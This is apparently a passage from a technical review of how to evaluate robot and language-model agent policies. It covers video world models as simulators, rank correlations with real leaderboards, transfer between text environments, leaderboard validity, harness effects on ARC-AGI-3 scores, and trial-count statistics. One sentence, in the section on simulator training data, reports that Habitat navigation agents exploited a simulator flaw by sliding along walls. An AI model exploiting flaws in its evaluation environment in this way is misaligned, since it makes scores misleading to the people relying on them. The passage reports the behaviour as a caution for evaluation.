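A video can look convincing without matching the policy's actions. Jeon and colleagues compared several ways of training a small video model on clips of a robot pushing objects. Two methods, which trained the model on frames it had generated, produced plausible videos that followed the actions less closely. A generated frame may show the arm slightly out of place, and training then pairs the recorded action with the wrong starting point.

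A video model trained only on real frames drifts. Each generated frame becomes input for the next, and the model was never trained on flawed input, so small errors build up. In the same experiment, the visible difference between this model's output and the true video, measured by LPIPS, rose from 0.055 in the first 14 generated frames to 0.106 in the next 15. RoboWorld's training method mixes real frames with partly self-generated ones, and its score rose only from 0.053 to 0.077.

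Video models tend to get physics wrong when the gripper touches something. In RoboWorld's clips, objects sometimes broke up or changed shape on contact. Other models show failed attempts as successes, which matters more for a ranking. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested video models on actions from four policies, using a physics simulator as ground truth, and found that the baseline models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Their estimated success rates were off by 12.92 percentage points on average, against 7.08 for DreamTrue's own model. The overestimates were clearest where true success was low. A policy that misses many grasps has more failures that can be shown as successes, so its estimated success rate rises more than that of a policy that seldom misses. This narrows the gap between them, and a little noise can then reverse their order.

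Video models differ greatly in how often they show success when a task should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) tested this by altering tasks so that they should fail and having human annotators count the videos that showed success. Success appeared in 60.0% of clips from DreamDojo-2B, 37.9% from Happy Horse and none from Wan2.1-14B, with about 30 clips per model. *ProWorld* (2026) reports fewer false successes after adding simulated failures to the training data.

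The judge can also be wrong. RoboWorld uses GPT-4o as the judge, and it scored about 100 sampled clips roughly one point higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 5. It sometimes marked a clip as successful when the scene had hardly changed. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) warns that such a judge may reward plausible-looking outcomes and miss small errors in the action.

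Running a video model faster can change how it ranks policies. Many video models begin each frame as random noise and refine it over several steps, so using fewer steps saves time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies inside five video models. With only two steps, some of the models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order, while others ranked all three policies correctly.

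### Edited scenes with real counterparts

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested shift most directly, by altering the scenes and then rebuilding them with real props. They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the images from a two-armed robot's four cameras, and compared eight versions of one vision-language-action policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device.

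The first test covered familiar conditions, with five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. The video model generated eight-second episodes, and people judged whether each one succeeded. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but they ranked the eight policies accurately and correlated strongly with the real rates.

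For the shifted tests, an image-editing model changed the view from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo 2 filled in the other three views. Five of the policies then faced four kinds of change:

- **Background:** a red, green or blue cloth on the table.
- **Small distractor:** an unfamiliar soft toy, 8 to 10 centimetres in size.
- **Large distractor:** a soft toy of 25 to 30 centimetres.
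- **Object:** an unfamiliar thing to handle, such as a toy jeep or a teacup, with a matching instruction.

The experimenters first asked which change would most harm Policy A, the best performer in familiar scenes. Veo predicted that a new object would do the most harm, followed by a new background, and that both kinds of distractor would do the least. Across the changes, predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06.

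These two figures compare conditions for one policy, so they don't measure whether Veo can be used to pick the right policy. They are also imprecise, since with only four conditions, unrelated results would give a correlation of 0.86 or higher about 7% of the time. If the MMRV came from one pair of conditions ranked in the wrong order, those conditions differed by 12 percentage points on the real robot.

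The experimenters also compared the five policies under each change. Predicted and real success rates correlated strongly, especially for backgrounds and distractors. With new objects, all the policies did badly both in the video and in reality, so they were hard to rank. Because of this floor effect, the result is little evidence of whether Veo can simulate new objects well enough to rank policies. A better test would use objects that some of the policies could handle.

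The clips were still useful for diagnosis. In many of its failures with new objects, Policy A went to a familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it went for a banana. A video model can also simulate situations that would be dangerous to stage. In one clip, Policy A reached for a red block and touched a person's hand, and the experimenters saw the same behaviour when they repeated the scene with props.

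Choromanski and colleagues found contact with small objects hard to simulate. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Many household tasks also take much longer than eight seconds, and generating consistent episodes of a minute or more remains a goal. Since all eight policies were versions of one model, the results don't show how Veo would rank policies with different designs.

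### Replaying a real leaderboard

RoboWorld compared more varied policies over longer episodes. It trained its video model on the DROID dataset and took the real results from RoboArena. Jeon and colleagues ran eight publicly available policies in the model from the starting images of RoboArena episodes, producing 4,186 clips. This took 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors, or about a minute and a half per clip.

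The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard. Swapping two adjacent policies in a ranking of eight would lower the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.976, so the two rankings were nearly identical.

Part of this success came from how the judge, GPT-4o, scored the clips. It gave partial credit for how far a policy had got before the video went wrong. With pass-or-fail scoring, a policy that picked up the right object would be marked as a failure if the object then vanished from the video. GPT-4o judged progress from the two fixed cameras and used the wrist camera, where most of the visual faults appear, only to detect those faults. The Spearman correlation was 0.922 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.862 when the wrist view also counted towards success. The final result comes from the same leaderboard used to compare these scoring rules,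 so 0.970 may be slightly optimistic for a new set of policies.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like eight unusual places, including a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating theatre. Scores from these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. However, that leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the policies in a real mine or spacecraft. A video model whose predictions were unaffected by the new surroundings would also have matched it. The ranking stayed much the same after the edits, but the correct ranking in those places is unknown.

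### Test cases from the simulator's own training distribution

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate, small video model for each task. For each real task, one person recorded about 600 episodes of free play with the robot in around six hours. The simulator runs steadily for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card, so drift is much less of an obstacle.

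The comparison covered four types of policy, including snapshots from partway through training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and on the real robot. The two sets of scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, although the simulator's scores were slightly too high on every task except block pushing.

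The 20 arrangements for each task came from the simulator's training distribution, so they only test whether the simulator ranks policies correctly in conditions its data covered. They leave out the shifts a developer might worry about, such as a differently shaped mug, a stiffer rope, different lighting or objects placed outside the usual area. Under these shifts, the policy and the simulator both have to generalise, and they may do so differently. For instance, the simulator might make an unfamiliar mug behave like the familiar one, hiding the failure the developer wanted to find.

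A video model can be inaccurate for new policies even when the scene is familiar. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model, much as the navigation agents in Habitat gained from sliding along walls. Free-play data probably helps, because it contains a wider range of contacts than successful demonstrations do.

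### How one very weak policy inflates a correlation

In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) had much less success with a video model on RoboArena policies. They ran seven policies from 40 randomly chosen scenes in Ctrl-World, a video model trained on DROID. The correlation with real performance was high across all seven policies, but only 0.05 when PG-Bin was excluded. PG-Bin had an average real progress score of 0.051, while the other six scored between 0.350 and 0.459.

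Five invented policies show how this can happen:

| Policy | Real success rate | Rate in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| L | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| M | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| N | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For K, L, M and N alone, the Pearson correlation is exactly 0, so the video model gives no information about which of them is better. Adding Z raises the correlation to 0.98 because the four good policies are so close together, compared with their distance from Z, that the data are almost just two points, which a straight line always fits.

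Spearman correlation is also 0 for the four good policies, but it rises only to 0.5 when Z is added, because it uses only ranks. MMRV is only 0.032 for all five, because it gives a small penalty for confusing policies with such similar success rates. The correlation of 0.98 is accurate for the five policies together, but it doesn't help a developer who already knows that Z is bad and has to choose among the rest. A study should therefore report the correlation with and without any such outlier.

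Large differences in ability have the same effect even without an outlier, and probably did among the RT-1 snapshots in the SIMPLER tests. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 for Ctrl-World across five versions of the policy π0.5 that differ in capability. That comparison used a physics simulator as the ground truth, so it isn't directly comparable with AnyRank's 0.05, but the spread in ability probably explains much of the difference. An earlier study, *WorldGym* (Yang), also reported that a video model preserved the order of policies of different versions, sizes and stages of training.

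### Why did two studies of RoboArena disagree?

PG-Bin probably raises RoboWorld's Pearson correlation too. *OSCAR* (2026) lists PG-Bin among RoboArena's publicly available policies, so it was most likely one of RoboWorld's eight policies. But PG-Bin can't account for the Spearman correlation of 0.970, because if PG-Bin came last in both rankings, the correlation among the other seven would still be about 0.95.

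The number of scenes may explain more. RoboWorld averaged over 500 clips per policy, and Jeon and colleagues found that agreement with the leaderboard improved as they added trials. Badithela and colleagues used 40 scenes. With 40 pass-or-fail trials, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and the six closely matched policies span only 11 points. Even a perfect video model could therefore have put them in the wrong order. A separate set of 20 real trials per policy also failed to give a strong ranking of the six.

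The two studies also chose scenes differently. RoboWorld started each policy from scenes in which it had already had a real trial, so a lucky or unlucky set of scenes could affect both its real and simulated scores. A developer with a new policy needs predictions for scenes where the policy hasn't run. Because the video models differed as well, running Ctrl-World from RoboWorld's scenes, with the same judge, would help separate these explanations.

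Badithela and colleagues conclude that existing simulators and video models only weakly predict real performance over large, varied sets of starting conditions. On single tasks, the correlation between video and real performance was 0.89 for folding a towel but 0.18 for putting a carrot in a bowl. Contact may be part of the problem, since *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that small modelling errors in contact-heavy tasks can make rankings inconsistent.

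For now, a developer can reasonably use a video model to discard a policy as weak as PG-Bin, or to look for failures worth checking on the robot. Choosing between close competitors still takes real trials, and even a good video ranking may not reduce their number by much. Badithela and colleagues used video scores to help plan real tests, with a statistical method that limits the risk of a wrong ranking even if the scores are misleading. On the towel task, where the video model did well, this reduced the real trials needed from 204 to 195.

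## Do rankings of language-model agents carry over to new environments?

A language-model agent is a policy whose observations and actions are mostly text. It receives an instruction, such as a request to buy a red cotton shirt for under $30. It then writes a command, reads the response and repeats until it finishes or runs out of turns. Its environment may be a web shop, a search engine or a factory's maintenance records.

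Developers usually start with a model that already follows instructions and improve it by reinforcement learning in such an environment. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

A = (R − average of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where R is the return of the attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed (R = 1) and six fail (R = 0), each success has A = 1.73 and each failure A = −0.58. Training makes the text the model wrote in the successes more likely and the text it wrote in the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing, so the method only works on tasks that the model can already do occasionally.

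### What counts as a new environment

For a robot, the dynamics are physics. For a language-model agent, Luo and colleagues include the logic of a text parser and the responses of an external tool. Several kinds of change can therefore make a test new:

- **Tasks.** The agent has to find a different product in the same shop.
- **Tools.** The agent has other functions to call, or loses some that it relied on.
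- **Action format.** BabyAI, a grid-world game, lists the valid actions at every step. ALFWorld, a simulated household, doesn't, and it answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens."
- **Domain.** The agent moves from shopping to, say, laboratory work, which requires different background knowledge.
- **Wording.** The user makes the same request in other words.

Most moves to a new environment combine several of these changes. For example, an agent that goes from BabyAI to a web shop faces a new domain, new commands and much longer text.

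### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one environment at a time and tested each of them in all five. Besides BabyAI and ALFWorld, they used WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (crafting items from recipes). They started from two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and averaged eight attempts per task. The held-in gain is the improvement in the training environment, and the held-out gain is the average improvement in the other four. These are the scores of the larger model, out of 100:

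| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-in gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
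| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The held-in gains average 41.5 points and the held-out gains 3.4. For the smaller model, the averages are 50.7 and 3.3.

For both model sizes, the best agent in each environment is the one that trained there. A developer who compares all five agents in WebShop will therefore pick the WebShop agent. In ALFWorld, that agent does worse than the model did before any training.

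The agents might still have a stable order once the specialists are left out. For any two environments, three of the five agents trained in neither, which gives three pairs of agents to compare. Ten pairs of environments give 30 comparisons for each model size. In the published scores, the two environments agreed on the order of the agents in 16 of the 30 comparisons for the larger model and 18 for the smaller one. Unrelated rankings would agree in about 15. Some of the scores differ by less than a point, so noise must account for part of this pattern, but not all of it. With both model sizes, WebShop and BabyAI gave identical rankings of the three agents trained in neither, while WebShop and TextCraft gave exactly opposite rankings of theirs.

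Some of the transfer has a plausible explanation. The agent trained in SearchQA gained 18 points in WebShop, and Xi and colleagues found that it had learned to search for key details, whereas the original model pasted the whole instruction into the search box. They attribute the BabyAI agent's collapse in WebShop to its training environment, which always listed the valid actions, so the agent came to depend on the list. This explanation is incomplete, because the smaller model, trained with the same lists, improved in WebShop from 15.3 to 28.4.

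The best training environment also depended on the size of the model. TextCraft gave the largest held-out gain for the larger model and the smallest for the smaller one, and the rankings of the five training environments for the two models have a Spearman correlation of −0.3. A team that chose its training environment by experimenting on the smaller model could easily have chosen badly for the larger one.

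Skills carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model on only the easier half of WebShop's tasks raised its score on the harder half from 17.4 to 77.5. The ranking of agents could still change between easy and hard tasks. Of two agents using the smaller model, the one trained on easy tasks scored higher on easy tasks (90.3 to 86.1) but lower on hard ones (75.3 to 84.5).

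### Which training environments do least harm

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a training environment good for an agent whose final use is unknown. They used Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory with more tools and longer tasks than ALFWorld's household). They trained in one environment for 150 steps and tested in the other three, using three random seeds.

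The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so reinforcement learning had few successes to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate example attempts from SciWorld, WebShop and ALFWorld. The results below are for agents trained from this model with reinforcement learning. To compare training environments, they ranked the agents in each unfamiliar environment and added up each agent's ranks, so a lower sum is better.

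| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks elsewhere | Success in SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | | 18.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | 13.8 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | 10.0 |

The second and third columns show the two properties that Liu and colleagues think matter. State information richness is how much text the agent must process at each step. Planning complexity is the length of the plan a task needs, which they estimate by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. SciWorld and Sokoban, which are fairly high on both, had the best sums of ranks.

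Realism mattered less, since training in Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved more of the agent's ability in SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld looks far more like SciWorld. Both agents still got worse at SciWorld, and success fell in all 12 combinations of training environment and unfamiliar test environment.

The evidence for the two properties is suggestive at best, and Liu and colleagues call it indicative rather than conclusive. With only four environments, many other properties would match the ranking just as well. ALFWorld's attempts were only two steps shorter than Sokoban's, and WebShop, which had by far the shortest attempts, harmed performance in SciWorld the least.

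They tested one of the properties more directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, to what the agent read in half of its training attempts. Total success in unfamiliar environments rose in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% in relative terms, according to the published success rates. This is better evidence that richer states help, because the added text was the only change. Most agents still did worse in unfamiliar environments than before training.

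Differences in preparation could also reverse the ranking of two agents from one environment to another. Liu and colleagues trained a second starting model with a short run of reinforcement learning in WebShop instead of the imitation stage. After both models had trained in ALFWorld, the agent warmed up by imitation scored 30.5% in WebShop, against 15.2% for the other, but only 9.8% in Sokoban, against 14.0%. The imitation examples had included WebShop but not Sokoban. The warmed-up agent would have ranked higher on a benchmark of domains that the examples covered, but might have ranked lower on a benchmark of other domains.

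This may also explain why scores in unfamiliar environments mostly fell here but mostly rose in the experiments of Xi and colleagues. The warmed-up model had recently been trained on three of the four environments, so it could lose what it had learned there. The two studies also used different models, so the cause is uncertain.

### A competition with a hidden round

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 2025 competition for industrial agents that made it possible to check whether a leaderboard predicts results on new tasks. Neither training study set out to check this. The agents had to answer questions about equipment such as chillers, for instance by reading sensor data, diagnosing faults and writing work orders.

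Every entry used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, with its weights frozen, so the policies differed only in the prompts and code around the model. In the planning track, teams rewrote the prompts that make the model plan. In the execution track, they rewrote the code that carries out the plan. Teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar classes of equipment.

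Of the 149 registered teams, 24 got a public score above zero and 11 completed both tracks, so the correlations rest on far fewer entries than the headline number suggests:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Distinct public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |

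In the execution track, the average score hardly changed between the public and hidden scenarios, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The public leader fell from 72.73% to 45.45%, while two teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. The public leader therefore scored at least 18 percentage points below the best team on the hidden scenarios.

Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance. That is too strong for 13 entries, because the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The scores are also coarse, since each of the 11 scenarios is worth about nine points. The leader's fall amounts to three scenarios, and chance alone could easily produce it, because a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 15 points over 11 trials.

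In planning, the public ranking was more informative, but several entries tied at the top on 72.73%, so a developer could not use it to choose among them. One was the organisers' starter template with cosmetic edits. Another had a prompt about 12 times as long, with worked examples, and scored 63.64% on the hidden scenarios. Other leading public entries scored 54.55% and 45.45% there.

Part of the 11-point average drop in planning probably comes from selection. If a team makes many attempts and keeps the best, its public score is partly luck that won't recur. The unfamiliar equipment may account for the rest, and the design can't separate the two.

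Even the official result depended on how the scores were combined. The final score gave the public round twice the weight of the hidden one. A measure of how closely the answers matched in meaning was supposed to count for 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the other measures ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scale and track weights, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

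### Ranking by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, respond to results like these with a proposal. They argue that leaderboards should judge agents by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between an agent ranking on the tasks used for scoring and the ranking on tasks outside that set. They suggest three tests, in order of increasing shift:

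- **Held-out scenarios.** Split the benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of task types in both parts, and compare the rankings. Agents should pass this easily, so a pass means little and a failure is damning.
- **Held-out subsets.** Rank the agents on all but one group of tasks, test them on the group left out, and repeat for each group. A ranking made on chillers might, for example, have to predict the order on hydraulic pumps.
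- **Reworded tasks.** Keep the meaning but change the form, by paraphrasing the request, renaming "Chiller 6" as "Unit-CHX-06", expressing the dates differently or adding irrelevant context.

The second test comes closest to measuring what a buyer of such an agent needs to know. The third is useful because, unlike in the others, the right answer stays the same, so any change in the ranking must come from how the agents handle the wording or from noise.

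The correlation describes a benchmark, not an agent, so the proposal also includes a score for each agent c:

PV(c) = α · (average score) − β · (variation in rank across the tests) − γ · (spread of scores across scenarios).

The spread is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, and α, β and γ are weights still to be chosen. This formula shares some of the problems of ranking by the generalisation gap. An agent that always comes last receives no penalty for variation in rank. If scenarios are simply pass or fail, the interquartile range is 0 for an agent that passes 80% of them, 1 for one that passes 60%, and 0 again for one that passes 20%. The plan is to choose the weights that best predict rankings on the second and third tests, but those rankings then can't also serve as independent evidence that the score works.

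*Beyond Static Leaderboards* sets out in advance what would count against its position. The position requires, among other things, that the rank correlation be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests and that an agent from the top three fall out of the top five in at least 10% of the random splits. The first condition is easier to meet than it looks because noise lowers a measured correlation. On a test with 11 scenarios, the correlation could be below 0.85 even if the true order never changed.

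The paper reports no new experiments and says that existing evidence is too limited to confirm its case. It treats the −0.13 from the competition as only suggestive. Some of its other evidence concerns success rates instead of ranks. In one set of maintenance tests, success fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were worded as loosely as an operator might word them. These drops are serious, but they would not change the ranking if every agent's success rate fell by the same amount. A study by Bandel and colleagues, which the paper cites, is more relevant because it found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks.

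All three tests also take place within one benchmark. Stronger evidence would link benchmark rankings to data from real deployments, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises. The paper lists the lack of such data as a gap.

### When the test setup changes the order

An agent's score can change even when the tasks and the model stay the same, because it also depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, returns its commands to the environment and decides what it remembers. A well-documented case is ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of small games designed so that an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of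 100% means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

ARC Prize now reports two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses features that the model's own developer built. For OpenAI's models, it keeps their hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for one model on both, at six settings for how much it reasons:

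| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

If we treat the six settings as six policies, their rankings on the standard harness and with the adapter have a Spearman correlation of 0.72. The change of harness affects the gaps between scores more than their order. Scores differ by up to 45 points across settings on the standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter, because every setting is close to the ceiling. Someone choosing a setting for a product with the adapter's memory features would therefore learn little from the standard scores, and might decide on cost instead. With the adapter, the test cost more with no reasoning ($23,457) than at the maximum setting ($17,332).

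In November 2026, whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's model appeared to lead depended on the harness. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for the next OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that the perfect score depended on the adapter. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, so Fable 5.2 led by almost nine points when both models used that harness. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% reverses the order, but that comparison changes the harness as well as the model. A fair comparison with Astra's adapter score would need a run of Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's own memory features.

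The same dispute had arisen in July over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for keeping the model's reasoning between steps and condensing old context. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that Sol beat Anthropic's Opus 5 with these changes, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Zeng and colleagues built their own harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and use that program to plan. Their harness reached 95.35% on the public games, where Sol had scored 13.3%.

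Both sides are partly right, because they are ranking different things. An agent's policy includes its memory and tools as well as the model's weights, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning after every move produces a different policy from one that keeps it. A developer building their own harness may learn more from the standard test, while one buying the provider's complete system should test that system.

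Once several systems reach 100%, the score can't rank them, because it gives no credit for beating the human baseline, but the number of actions they take still could. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

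## How many policies and trials does a trustworthy ranking need?

Many published rankings of robot policies use only 5 to 20 trials per policy, and many tests of a metric compare only five or six policies. Chance can mislead a developer in three ways. With few trials, a policy's measured success rate can be far from its true one. With few policies, two unrelated rankings can agree by luck. And if all the trials take place in a few rooms, those rooms may happen to suit one policy. Running more trials in the same rooms helps only with the first problem.

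### Few trials per policy

Suppose policy P truly succeeds 60% of the time and policy Q 50%. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result when a developer runs both policies equally often:

| Trials of each policy | P ahead | Tie | Q ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68.5% | 10.3% | 21.2% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

With 20 trials of each policy, the developer fails to get the right order almost a third of the time. With 200, the order is nearly always right, but the developer doesn't know the true rates and so needs evidence that P's lead isn't luck. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of finding a difference significant at the 5% level requires nearly 390 trials of each policy. With 200, the chance is about 50%.

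Robot researchers usually run far fewer trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was most common. None reported confidence intervals or paired tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, cites an example with 20 trials per policy in which an 18-point gap still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse policy is better. It also says a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 real trials per policy, task and condition, but notes that the team chose this number without deriving it.

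Testing both policies from the same starting scenes can reduce the number of trials needed, because only scenes where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If the results of P and Q are unrelated, P succeeds alone in 30% of scenes and Q alone in 20%, and the developer still needs about 390 pairs of trials. If the policies mostly fail in the same scenes, and P succeeds alone in 15% and Q alone in 5%, about 155 pairs are enough. The survey's figure of 57 pairs for a 20-point gap matches the case where the policies' results differ in 30% of scenes. For a 5-point gap, Arkhangelskiy calculates that 600 to 1,500 pairs are needed.

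Timing each success can also reveal differences between policies that success rates miss. Arkhangelskiy tested four policies that moved objects from one bin to another, timed each successful placement, and compared the full distributions of times. With 25 to 30 episodes per policy and object, this separated two of the three closest pairs of policies, while success within 30 or 60 seconds separated none of them. But the test shows only that two policies differ, and which one was better depended on how Arkhangelskiy summarised the times. GR00T came first by success within 30 seconds, OpenPI by average speed relative to a human operator, and ACT by how often it would beat the human's time. No test separated GR00T from OpenPI, but ACT did behave differently from both, so more trials would not settle which summary to use.

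### Few policies in the comparison

A metric can also look good because the comparison includes few policies. Five policies have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orderings. For five policies, the Spearman formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/20, where d is again a policy's difference in rank, so a correlation of at least 0.7 requires Σd² to be 6 or less:

| Σd² | Spearman correlation | Orderings |
|---|---|---|
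| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 6 |

With five policies, 14 of the 120 possible orderings give a rank correlation of 0.7 or more, so a metric that ordered the policies at random would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time. To keep this chance at or below 5%, the correlation has to be at least 0.9. The threshold is 1 for four policies, 0.83 for six, 0.64 for eight and 0.56 for ten. With three policies, a random ordering would be perfect one time in six. In the 2026 comparison of three simulators, which used five policies, only two of the 11 correlations reached 0.9.

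Meeting these thresholds is a weak standard, because it only indicates that the metric is related to the target at all. The correlation of 0.970 that Jeon and colleagues found for eight policies is far too high to be luck, but it doesn't guarantee a similar correlation for another eight.

The thresholds also assume that every ordering is equally likely, which makes them too lenient when policies fall into obvious groups. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) ranked six policies by having vision-language models compare videos from a simulator. On the real robot, three policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of trials and the other three in 2% to 7%. A metric that separated these two groups but ordered the policies within each at random would have an average correlation of 0.77 with the real-robot ranking.

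The eight models that Wang and colleagues used as judges all did better than that. Two reached a correlation of 1 and six reached 0.943, which is the correlation when one pair of neighbouring policies is swapped. The judges' rankings differed in the order of X-VLA and π0.5, which had succeeded in 92 and 89 of 140 real trials. A difference of three trials can't establish which policy is better, so a ranking with a correlation of 0.943 may have been the right one. Noise like this in the target results limits how well anyone can measure a metric's accuracy.

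### Few test conditions

Repeated trials in one setup can give a precise answer that is wrong for other setups. In the *PhAIL* tests, moving the camera and the bin from the same side of the robot to opposite sides changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points. That is more than the gap between GR00T and OpenPI that the experiment was meant to measure.

Suppose again that P beats Q by 10 points on average, but that its lead varies from room to room with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a developer tests both policies k times in each of m randomly chosen rooms, the variance of the measured lead is roughly

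0.2²/m + 0.45/(mk),

where 0.45 is the variance due to chance in a single pair of trials. With 200 trials of each policy in 200 different rooms, the standard error is 5 points and Q comes out ahead about 2% of the time. With 40 trials in each of five rooms, the total is the same, but the standard error is 10 points and the wrong policy leads about 16% of the time. Even an unlimited number of trials in those five rooms would leave the chance at 13%, because the first term doesn't depend on k.

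In *PhAIL*, a robot moved many items per episode, but the items in each episode shared one starting arrangement and one set of lighting conditions. Treating every item as a separate trial would make the confidence intervals too narrow, so Arkhangelskiy calculated them by resampling whole episodes.

### RoboArena spreads the tests across many places

RoboArena, the source of the real results in several of the simulator and video-model studies, was designed to increase the variety of conditions. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe tests at seven academic institutions, which all used the same type of robot arm. Each comparison goes as follows:

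1. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their names from the evaluator.
2. The evaluator arranges any scene and writes any instruction.
3. The robot runs both policies, one after the other, from closely matched starting conditions.
4. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which one was better, and explains why.

The two policies in each comparison face the same scene, so scenes can vary freely between comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B to 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Atreya and colleagues extended it to allow for tasks of different difficulty and for policies that are unusually good at certain tasks.

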